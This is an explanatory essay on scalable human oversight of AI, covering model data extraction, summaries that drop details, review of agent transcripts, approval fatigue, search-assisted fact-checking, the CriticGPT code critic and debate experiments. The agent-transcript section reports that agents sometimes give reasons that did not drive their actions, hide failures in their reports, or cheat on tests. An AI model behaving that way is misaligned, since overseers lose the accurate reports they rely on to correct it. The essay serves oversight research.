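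Language models can extract facts on a far larger scale. To pool the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, researchers first have to fill in a table of facts about each study. Jansen, Liebenow and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction by generative artificial intelligence*, had eight models redo this work for 22 published reviews in psychology. The models extracted 312,329 data points from 2,179 studies. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, points out that this took the models less than an hour in total and would have taken a human coder more than 6,500 hours.

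The models' accuracy depended mostly on what they were looking for, and least on which model was used. Jansen and colleagues compared the results with the human coders' tables for 186 variables, such as a study's setting or the age of its participants. Accuracy was excellent for 12% of the variables, unacceptable on every measure for 20%, and acceptable on only some measures for another 46%. The models did better on a study's context than on the numbers needed to calculate effect sizes, which determine a meta-analysis's conclusion. Models have improved since, so the percentages are probably out of date.

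An overseer who knows that a model records countries reliably and standard deviations badly can skip the countries and check every standard deviation. Accuracy was also higher when the variables were defined in detail and when models agreed, according to IPN, the German research institute where Jansen works. The overseer could therefore start with the entries on which several models disagree, although models often share mistakes, as they did with the faked legal evidence.

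A model's omissions are harder to check than its wrong entries, because a wrong entry gives the analyst a value to look up, whereas she may not notice that an entry is missing. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, found that what the models they tested extracted was mostly right, but that all of them omitted key information. Macnamara warns of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which someone believes she has considered everything when she has seen only what the AI showed her. A careful analyst would also read a study's supplement, its preregistration and earlier versions of the text, which a model can't do if it has only the main article.

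### Reminders

A person can read everything and still fail to recall the right fact at the right moment. The American physician Clement McDonald asked whether doctors' omissions came from ignorance or from having too much to keep track of. In *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man* (1976), he gave doctors at an outpatient clinic printed reminders generated from their patients' records. If a patient was taking a diuretic, for example, the computer prompted the doctor to check the patient's blood potassium. The system held 390 such rules, according to Tang's *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*. One group of doctors got reminders for about two months while another went without, and then the groups swapped.

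The doctors acted on 51% of 327 events when the computer reminded them, and on 22% of 385 events when it didn't. McDonald concluded that many of the errors were probably due to "man's limitations as a data processor" rather than to correctable deficiencies.

The doubling alone does not prove this, because a reminder would also help a doctor who had never heard of the rule. Two other results make ignorance less likely. Doctors in their third year of postgraduate training benefited about as much as those in their first, and the order of the two periods made no significant difference. If the doctors had lacked knowledge, those who got reminders first should have learned from two months of them and done better once they stopped. *Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, Wilson and McCabe, 1980) describes a later trial that added references to the medical literature. The references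 did not significantly change how often doctors responded, and did not lead them to read any of the cited articles, although reprints were close at hand.

That second trial illustrates a risk with citations in general. A link to the evidence lets an overseer check a claim, but a busy overseer may act on the claim without opening the link. Tang also notes that the doctors were mostly being reminded of things they already meant to do. Even with reminders, they did not act on about half of the events, though some of those omissions may have been sound decisions about particular patients.

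Later systems have had smaller effects. In *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) pooled 122 trials with more than 1.2 million patients. On-screen prompts raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points, from about 39% to 45% in the typical trial. A quarter of the trials had gains of 10 to 62 points, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation. In the 30 trials that reported whether patients reached targets such as a healthy blood pressure, the median gain was 0.3 points.

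*Digital patient safety interventions in primary care* (Tsang, Planner and colleagues, 2026) covered 74 randomised trials and again found a smaller effect on what happened to patients than on what doctors did. The odds of handling medicines safely rose by 46%, which would take a clinic from doing so 40% of the time to about 49%. The odds of avoiding harm rose by 17%, according to ReachMD's *Digital Primary Care Tools Improve Patient Safety Measures* (2026). In a Chinese trial with 3,390 kidney patients, specialists trained the doctors in both groups, and adding decision support changed neither the doctors' behaviour nor the patients' outcomes, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Decision Support System Does Not Improve CKD Outcomes* (2026).

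For someone overseeing AI, the main limit is that a person has to write each rule in advance. The health service could program a reminder to compare the ages of patients in a trial with the ages in the forecast because it knows analysts get this wrong, but it can't program one for a mistake nobody has thought of.

### Summaries and what they leave out

A summary shortens a long document enough for a person to hold it in mind. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI tried to find out whether people could judge summaries of entire novels without reading the novels. The language model they used could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, broke the task into a tree:

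1. A program cuts the book into short passages.
2. The model summarises each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages in view so that it can follow the story.
3. The program joins a batch of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarises the batch.
4. The model repeats this with the new summaries until one summary covers the whole book.

People trained the model at individual points in the tree, by writing summaries or choosing the better of two. Someone judging the summary of a batch needed to read only the dozen short texts below it. Wu and colleagues estimated that having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per summary.

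The tree also makes it easy to check a fact. Suppose that in the final summary a character inherits a house. The overseer finds which summary one level down includes the inheritance, repeats this at each lower level, and reaches the original passage after a few steps.

Tracing a summary's statements back to the book doesn't help much with finding what is missing. Wu and colleagues say that the model's summaries contained important events but often left out important details or failed to grasp the wider context. The summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5% of books. For Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, the best-rated summary by the fully trained model began with his winning the presidency. It left out his childhood, his marriage and his primary race against Hillary Clinton, all of which the best human summary covered. Someone who had not read the book could have traced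 every statement in the model's summary without suspecting these omissions.

Today's models take in whole books at once, and their summaries are far better. But summarising itself has a weakness, because whether a detail matters can depend on another detail hundreds of pages away. The exclusion of patients over 80 looks minor on page 12, and a sensible summary of that page might drop it. The estimate on page 85 looks routine too. Suppose each detail independently has an 80% chance of surviving each of three rounds of summarising. Each then reaches the final summary 51% of the time, and both do only 26% of the time. The reader would usually see no sign of a contradiction, even if every sentence in the summary were true.

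An index and highlighting both avoid this by pointing into the document instead of replacing it. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment with 206 law students in which Nielsen and others compared AI summaries of legal complaints with AI highlighting of the complaints themselves. Highlighting cut the time the students needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. Perhaps the students felt they had to read the original anyway.

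### Reading the record of an AI agent

AI agents carry out long tasks on their own and leave records of what they did, called transcripts or traces. A trace may contain the model's written reasoning, each command it ran, the results, and messages to other agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe these records as dense, long, and spread over components that can change or disappear. Agents produce them faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

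Docent, a tool from the research laboratory Transluce, uses an AI model to read a collection of transcripts for a user. The user starts with a general concern, such as whether an agent is cheating on its tests, and makes it precise with the help of examples and follow-up questions from Docent. Docent then gives an answer with evidence from the transcripts. A collection can hold 400 million tokens, or roughly 300 million words. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take a person 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, so without software a person could review only a very small sample.

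It is unclear whether such tools make overseers more accurate, because nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of overseers with and without one. Transluce's researchers sensibly suggest testing this by asking people probing questions about an AI system after they have used the assistant and counting the right answers. For now, the best guide is the evidence on extraction from other documents. Overseers should be able to quickly confirm facts that an assistant reports with a link to the transcript, but they will probably miss misconduct that it fails to report.

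An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for a record of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions, or write reports that conceal failures. They also cite a study of experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If an overseer doesn't have time to read both the agent's report and the record of the commands it ran, she should read the record.

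### Approving actions by habit

Many agents ask for permission before they take certain actions, such as deleting a file. This is the most direct form of oversight, but it quickly uses up throughput. If an agent asks 120 times in a day and each request takes two minutes to judge properly, the overseer would spend four hours on requests that are nearly all harmless. Mitchell and colleagues write that users end up approving prompt after prompt and stop paying close attention, which they and others call approval fatigue.

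Much of the evidence for this comes from users' and developers' own accounts. A high approval rate would not show whether an overseer checks the requests. If one request in 120 is dangerous, a perfectly careful overseer approves more than 99% of requests, and so does one who presses "yes" without looking. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to plant harmful requests, as in the tests with planted errors, and count how many each overseer refuses.

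Across trials of clinical prompts, Kwan and colleagues found that systems which made doctors give a reason for not following the computer's advice had gains almost five points larger than systems that didn't. Effort discourages people from choosing an option, whether or not the option is right. A permission prompt that takes one key to approve and a typed explanation to refuse will push people towards approving. For actions that cannot be undone, a designer could make approving take more effort than refusing, and let the agent carry out harmless and reversible actions without asking. Like the scores in MASAI, this sorting would be only as good as the rule that decides which requests are harmless.

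### Whether checking means redoing the work

Some researchers think these tools cannot deliver both time savings and real oversight. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue this about police forces that use general-purpose AI to summarise evidence or assess risk. They accept that people can oversee a narrow system, such as one that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. It produces a score with a known error rate, and the officer adds what he knows about the case. A general-purpose model produces the analysis the officer would otherwise have written. To find an error in it, he must already know the right analysis or work it out, so he can't oversee the model without losing the time it was meant to save.

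MASAI fits Relins and Birks's account because its software was a narrow system that gave a score, but the default-judgment study does not. Its tool was built on GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, and Relins and Birks count any such tool as general-purpose AI, however narrow its task. Yet students who used it were both faster and more accurate. They could check whether the sentence the tool quoted gave the date of the last payment, instead of working out that date from 55 pages. Lawyers had also defined beforehand what counted as a correct answer.

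The objection is much stronger where the overseer needs to know that nothing important is missing. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that looks like an administrative convenience until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. She can quickly verify each sentence in it, but she has to read the original reports to learn whether it omits a remark that should have alarmed her. Similarly, she can't tell whether an analysis gives some evidence too much weight without considering the rest of the evidence.

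Even then, she may not have to redo all of it. Suppose the drug analysis rests on a table of 75 facts about each of 300 studies. Filling in the table by hand would take 900 hours, at three hours a study. The pharmacist could instead check a random 5% of the 22,500 entries, which would take about nine hours at half a minute each. To find out how much the AI omits, she could spend another 12 hours extracting the facts from four studies herself, without looking at its table. If the AI missed none of the 300 facts in them, she could be fairly confident that it misses no more than about 1% overall, provided that its omissions are not concentrated in a few studies. She would learn how reliable the table is with about a fortieth of the work. She would still probably miss a single omission that mattered, and Relins and Birks are right about errors of that kind.

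They are also right that oversight limits the savings. The students in the default-judgment study saved 26% of their time, and the radiologists in MASAI saved 44% of their reading. Jansen says he used to code two papers a day and now codes 15 to 20 with AI, but he gives no figure for his own accuracy at that speed. The pharmacist's checks would take 21 of her 24 hours, leaving her three to decide whether twelve-week trials can support a ten-year prediction, which she can't determine from the entries she has checked.

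## Tools for search

The pharmacist's checks so far cover only the 200 pages. They can't reveal the published correction to one of the trials, because the analysis doesn't mention it. She or a piece of software has to search outside the document to find it.

### How a search assistant works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built such software for people who check whether a chatbot's sentences are true. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe its five steps:

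1. The model splits a sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It sends queries about each claim to a search engine, which returns around five web pages per query, each with a short extract.
3. It selects the most useful quotations. A program checks that they match the extracts word for word.
4. It explains what the quotations show about each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

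In one example, the model checks a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. It splits the sentence into the claims that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of a person's daily requirement. It finds one page that lists the adult requirement as 40 mg a day and another that lists 58.8 mg in 100 g of strawberries, and it rates the sentence accurate.

The model runs the whole process 50 times. Its final verdict is the one that most usable runs reach, and its confidence is the share of usable runs that agree with it.

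Splitting, querying and quoting are search, while explaining and giving a verdict are the AI's attempt at judgment. Evidence-only assistance gives an overseer the sources and quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. An experimenter can show different people different parts of the output to find out whether they lacked the facts or misinterpreted them.

### Which parts of the output help

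Jain and colleagues tested the assistant on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. The AI matched the key on 87.7% of the sentences. Ordinary raters, recruited online and allowed to search the web, matched it on 75.1%. The majority verdict of five or six of these raters matched it on 80.6%, so part of the gap came from errors that most other raters didn't make. Combining several raters' verdicts can remove those errors without any new tool.

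The researchers then studied the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on only 60.5% of them. They compared ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The table shows five of the ten conditions.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
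|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% correction rate in the last column follows from the other figures in that row. One caption in the paper lists the unaided score as 69.3%, but the appendix lists it as 67.3%, which fits the split between right and wrong verdicts.

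Quotations raised accuracy by eight points where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts gained another seven points where the AI was right, but they caught far fewer of its errors than people working alone. They often followed the verdict even though they had the same quotations.

Raw search results made almost no difference, although every quotation came from them, and raters who saw only these results took the longest. These raters already had access to sources. The benefit came from having someone pick out the few lines that mattered. Choosing those lines is partly a judgment about relevance, so even evidence-only assistance leaves a little of the judgment to the AI.

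The six-point gain is about 18% of the distance between the unaided raters and the key. The true share of the gap is probably somewhat larger, because a single trained fact-checker would not always agree with the majority of three.

Evidence-only assistance was the only one of nine kinds of help that did significantly better than no help (p = 0.023). But if none of the nine had any effect, at least one result that strong would still turn up about one time in five. The evidence that showing reasoning and verdicts together does harm is much stronger (p < 0.001).

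A bonus for accuracy did not remove that harm. When Jain and colleagues offered one, unaided raters scored 67.1% instead of 61.4% on the sentences the AI got wrong. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus. Every kind of help also slowed raters down, and quotations slowed them more than most, perhaps because raters were opening the linked pages. A search tool can therefore reduce an overseer's throughput somewhat.

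The 280 sentences were a hard test for the AI's verdicts, because many of the verdicts were wrong. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, the AI would have to be right about three times in four before raters with its full output did better than raters with just the evidence. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some other kinds of help did do better than evidence alone. An overseer who cares mainly about catching the AI's errors would still want the quotations without the verdict.

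### Search for people who start with nothing

The unaided raters at Google DeepMind could use the web, so the experiment shows only what the assistant's searching added to their own. In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave one group no sources. They asked 80 people to judge claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw ten paragraphs that software had retrieved from Wikipedia, some saw an explanation and verdict that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs, and some saw both.

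| What participants saw | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | – |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The paragraphs raised overall accuracy from 59% to 73%, closing about a third of the gap to a perfect score. Explanations raised it to 74% in less than half the time the paragraphs took. But ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so participants would have been more accurate if they had copied them. Adding the paragraphs to an explanation did not reliably protect people from the explanation's mistakes. People who had both caught fewer of those mistakes than people who had only the paragraphs.

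Si and colleagues also showed participants arguments for both sides. These participants got 56% right when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but only 73% when it was right. Overall, they did no better than people who had read only the paragraphs.

ChatGPT's explanations here were at least based on retrieved text. Help from a model that has not searched can be worse than no help. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed raters three possible answers, with reasons, from a model without search access. On one set of factual questions, these raters' majority answers were 26.3 percentage points less accurate than those of raters without help, although the comparison was observational.

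### Whether people open the sources

Citations can make an overseer trust an answer more even if she never opens them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they included citations, even random ones. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), clickable sources made people more likely to accept an AI's correct answers and less likely to accept its wrong ones. Explanations made them more likely to accept both. A review of such work in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) concludes that checking sources helps people decide when to rely on an AI but does not end overreliance.

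Whether people read the evidence depends a lot on how easy it is to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that in one earlier experiment people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, 208 people each judged eight of an AI's fact-checks, with two evidence documents for each that opened in the same window, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% among people who saw no explanation and 55% to 57% among those who did, so an explanation seems to replace some of the reading.

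Participants in all the groups still accepted the AI's prediction in 36% of the cases where it was wrong. Everyone had the evidence, so the experiment didn't measure how many wrong predictions they would have accepted without it.

### When the overseer is a specialist

People who know a subject may gain more from an AI's reasoning than lay raters do. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own fields. They hid some claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists could consult the literature and were confident in their ratings, but they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

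The specialists then rechecked the claims on which an AI agent disagreed with them, using the agent's evidence, reasoning and verdict. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents.

In the first of these rounds, the specialists' accuracy rose from about 62% to 92% where the agent was right and fell from 59% to 49% where it was wrong. The lay raters showed the same pattern, with much smaller gains relative to their losses. But 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set contained planted errors, so a specialist who just became more suspicious of everything would also have scored higher. No group took a second look without an agent, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

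This suggests that an AI's reasoning about drug interactions might help the pharmacist, while its reasoning about the statistical model might persuade her without helping her.

### Using people only where the AI is unsure

Jain and colleagues also combined people with the AI. They accepted the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority verdict on the other 280 sentences, the hard ones. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences (about 236 errors). Routing the hard sentences to people raised accuracy to 89.3% (about 205 errors) when the raters worked unaided and to 91.3% (about 167 errors) when they had quotations to work from.

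This is complementarity, but search probably produced only part of the last two-point gain. People who had taken part before could join the evidence round, and they may have improved with practice. In a later round, practised raters without any help raised the combined accuracy to 90.3%, achieving half of that gain. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which slightly inflates all the combined scores.

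About 125 of the 167 remaining errors were on sentences where the AI was confident. No person reviewed those sentences under this rule, so a better search tool for the raters could not have removed any of these errors. Gains from routing vary by task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an improvement of only 0.4 points over the AI alone.

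### What practice did to the gap

Raters in the later round scored 82.7% unaided on the full set, compared with 75.1% at the start. On the 280 hard sentences, they scored 74.1%, compared with 67.3% for the earlier unaided group. This rise of almost seven points was slightly larger than the gain from quotations.

Quotations no longer measurably helped these raters. The full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made them worse, at 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that help has to change as the people using it improve.

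Most likely, the raters had learned to find and choose sources on their own. Perhaps some of the weaker ones had also stopped taking part. Either way, a health service with new reviewers might gain six points from a search assistant, but a year later be paying for a tool they no longer need. A few weeks of practice with feedback might produce the same gain. However, this result covers only single sentences from a chatbot, and practice would not enable a pharmacist to read 300 studies within a week.

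### Searching after seeing the AI's answer

People often start searching when they already know what the AI concluded. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation with their questions on surgery, law and Lojban, and told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

Their first experiment allowed no outside sources. The 192 participants answered four questions each, then questioned a language model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half had first read arguments that a model had written for both possible answers. This group scored 73% and the other 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate.

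In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer although the model had originally given the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together an answer from its responses, or both. They had no other source to compare it with, so a model that was wrong but consistent would have given them much less to work with.

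In the second experiment, which added web research, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help people check its answer.

The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, while copying GPT-4 would have scored 75%. The lists may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a layperson to something useful. In the first wave, participants with the list did slightly worse than those without it. That difference disappeared in the second wave, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

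After 20 minutes of research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people's confidence in the whole answer grew whenever they found support for any part of it. For example, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed by one word. GPT-4 explained that both began with the words for "At the funeral, I". Someone who looked those words up would find GPT-4 was right about them and might trust it more, but would have learned nothing about which translation was correct.

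Ten other people answered the same questions with web search and no AI, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Participants in the first experiment scored 55% before any help, on questions from the same fields. If the two groups were comparable, 20 minutes of searching closed about 40% of the gap between 55% and a perfect score on the experts' answer key. This estimate is very rough because it comes from ten people, and it includes the effect of extra time as well as search.

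These results seem to conflict with the finding that evidence does no harm when the AI is wrong. But the raters with evidence-only assistance never saw a verdict, whereas these participants read one before they started searching. The questions here were also much harder, and neither experiment directly compared searching first with reading the verdict first. Recchia and colleagues limit their null results to the simple methods and settings they tested. Still, an overseer loses little by searching first and writing down a provisional answer before she looks at the AI's. The pharmacist can do this for the drug's effect if nobody has already told her what the report recommends.

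### When search fails

Sometimes no source has the answer. If no trial of the new drug has lasted longer than twelve weeks, the pharmacist cannot find out by searching how many strokes it prevents in ten years. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their checking software, which can compare a claim with the literature but cannot run a new experiment when the literature has no answer.

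A failed search can look much like a missing answer. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on the rest. One participant, judging the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times, found a couple of tours in the articles and nothing about eleven, and decided the claim was true. If the pharmacist's search finds no correction to a trial, either there is none or her query missed it. She can test the tool on a few trials she knows were later corrected.

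The answer may also be spread across a long document rather than stated in one passage. Huang and colleagues found that four programs that checked claims from research reports mainly against short extracts were right only 53% to 59% of the time. A program that searched for whole documents and ran follow-up queries on each one was right 83% of the time with the same language model. An assistant that returns two-sentence quotations is therefore better suited to checking a price or a date than a conclusion about 300 studies.

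Other searches return sources that disagree, as in the strawberry example. The assistant quoted one page that gives 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g and another that says the content is highly variable and generally between 5 and 50 mg, but it used only the 58.8 in its reasoning. At 5 mg, 100 g of strawberries would supply an eighth of an adult's daily need, and the claim would look doubtful. A reader would have to look at the quotations to see the conflict, and would then still have to decide which figure to use.

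That decision is hard for a reader who doesn't know the field. Warren and colleagues left out the names of their sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable each one was from its format, its language and, above all, whether it contained statistics, which were enough to make some participants trust a document more. Names would have helped, but a reputable source can also be out of date or in dispute, and a reader can't tell that from an accurate quotation. The pharmacist would know that a correction overrides the trial report it corrects, but a lay rater who saw one figure from each, both from the same respected journal, might choose either.

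## Tools that point to possible errors

A search tool helps the pharmacist only once she knows what to look for. She can hardly judge whether 200 pages of analysis are sound. But if someone told her that the table on page 140 gives monthly prices where the model needs yearly ones, she could check that in a minute.

Researchers have tried three ways of turning the broad question into narrow ones like this. An AI critic reads the work and lists possible flaws. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's reasoning in front of a human judge. In subtask delegation, an AI system splits the question into smaller ones and passes some of them to people. The overseer must still use judgment with each method, since a flaw an AI reports may not exist, and the smaller questions may be the wrong ones.

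### A critic for computer code

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, so errors that the raters miss can enter its training. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the long-superseded GPT-4 family, built at OpenAI to help raters review code. It quotes a piece of the code and comments on what is wrong with it. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether a file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT commented that someone could bypass this check by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer can confirm this immediately, because "/safedir2" begins with the same characters.

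The training relied mainly on planted bugs:

1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT wrote to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the code. The bug is supposed to escape it in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this.
3. The contractor rates several critiques of the altered code, noting whether they mention the planted bug and whether they invent others.
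4. Another model learns to predict these ratings, and the critic learns to write critiques that this model rates highly.

Contractors from the same pool also reviewed code themselves. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. Raters who didn't know the source of each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on bugs ChatGPT had made by itself.

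People invented the fewest bugs. CriticGPT invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments covered the serious problems about as fully as CriticGPT alone, and invented fewer bugs. They often deleted one of its comments but less often added one of their own. So they mainly filtered out false alarms, and a bug that CriticGPT missed probably had a good chance of being missed by the team too.

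The experiment compared reviews, and nobody had to accept or reject the code. Both sets of test programs had known bugs, so the results don't show how often a person with CriticGPT would reject sound code, and nobody can use them to calculate what share of the gap CriticGPT closes. The programs were also short, unlike the large codebases that coding agents now work on.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had marked "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, people who rechecked the answer with the critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. When a second rater rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they found one 6% of the time. Some of the difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

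### Why the contractors missed more

Studies of AI assistance seldom explain why unaided people did badly. McAleese and colleagues looked through the contractors' reviews and ranked three causes. The most important was that people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. The second was that they lacked domain knowledge, such as how a particular Python library behaves. The third was that some bugs were very hard for anyone to spot.

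If that order is right, most of the contractors' shortfall had little to do with judgment. A reviewer who makes two comments where the critic makes four has questioned less of the code, which looks like a limit on how much they could check. But 50 minutes is a long time for a short program, and a reviewer who got bored or stopped after finding one bug would also make fewer comments. Ignorance of a library is partly a search problem, because the contractors could open the manual, but they had no reason to look up a function if they didn't know it behaved oddly.

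The ranking is the researchers' impression, and they did not vary the causes one at a time. An experimenter could vary them separately by paying some reviewers to write as many comments as the critic and giving others a summary of the relevant library.

Some of the critic's lead came from making more claims. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. OpenAI's researchers could adjust this trade-off by having CriticGPT write 28 candidate critiques and varying the bonus for length when choosing among them. Their usual setting produced about four comments per critique.

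An overseer's best setting depends on how much time false alarms take and how often they mislead her. Suppose a critic flags 20 passages in the drug analysis, three of which contain real errors, and the pharmacist needs 15 minutes to check each passage. She finds three errors in five of her 24 hours, which is worth the time. A critic that flags 80 passages and catches one more error would take up 20 hours. Some of the flags will also concern the statistical model, where she can't tell an invented flaw from a real one, so a longer list gives her more chances to send back a good report.

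Developers have since used critics in large-scale training, but without a human reviewer. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) mention in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that developers have trained models for mathematical reasoning by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism. Current models would surely catch more of OpenAI's planted bugs than CriticGPT did, but it is much less clear how much they would improve a human reviewer's accuracy, because nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with people and recent models.

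### Debate before a human judge

No second AI system responded to CriticGPT's comments, but Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed such an exchange in 2018. Two equally capable systems would defend opposite answers, a person would decide which had won, and training would reward the winner. The three researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so honesty would be the winning strategy.

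*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a debate narrows a question. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The second disputes a single step, which calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. The judge now only has to look up the version number, without needing to understand the program.

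Early experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers argued for a right or a wrong answer to questions about the QuALITY stories and chose up to three short supporting passages. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. In each round they saw the story alone, the story with both sides' passages, or the story with both sides' passages and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and passages. Adding the arguments had no clear effect.

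*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether arguments would help judges if the two sides responded to each other. The study added counter-arguments, kept the better half of 32 judges, and gave them five minutes per judgment. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the passages, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference could be due to chance.

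Debate did help in the experiment by Michael and colleagues that hid the stories from the judges. Most of the 19 people who argued and judged came from New York University's debating team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of sessions in which they questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges started at about 50% accuracy, and the researchers put the realistic maximum at about 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 80% of that gap and a single adviser closed about 56%.

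When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with one adviser. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and it was bad at misleading judges. When it was the single adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. Later models argued better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that, in a 2024 experiment by Khan and others, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the text, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

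### How much of the benefit is search

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that hiding text from judges leaves their reasoning abilities intact. The gap it creates is therefore mostly in how much text judges can get through and what they can find, and the two rival debaters serve as a way to search the text. The passages they selected were also the only thing that helped when judges could skim the story for 90 seconds.

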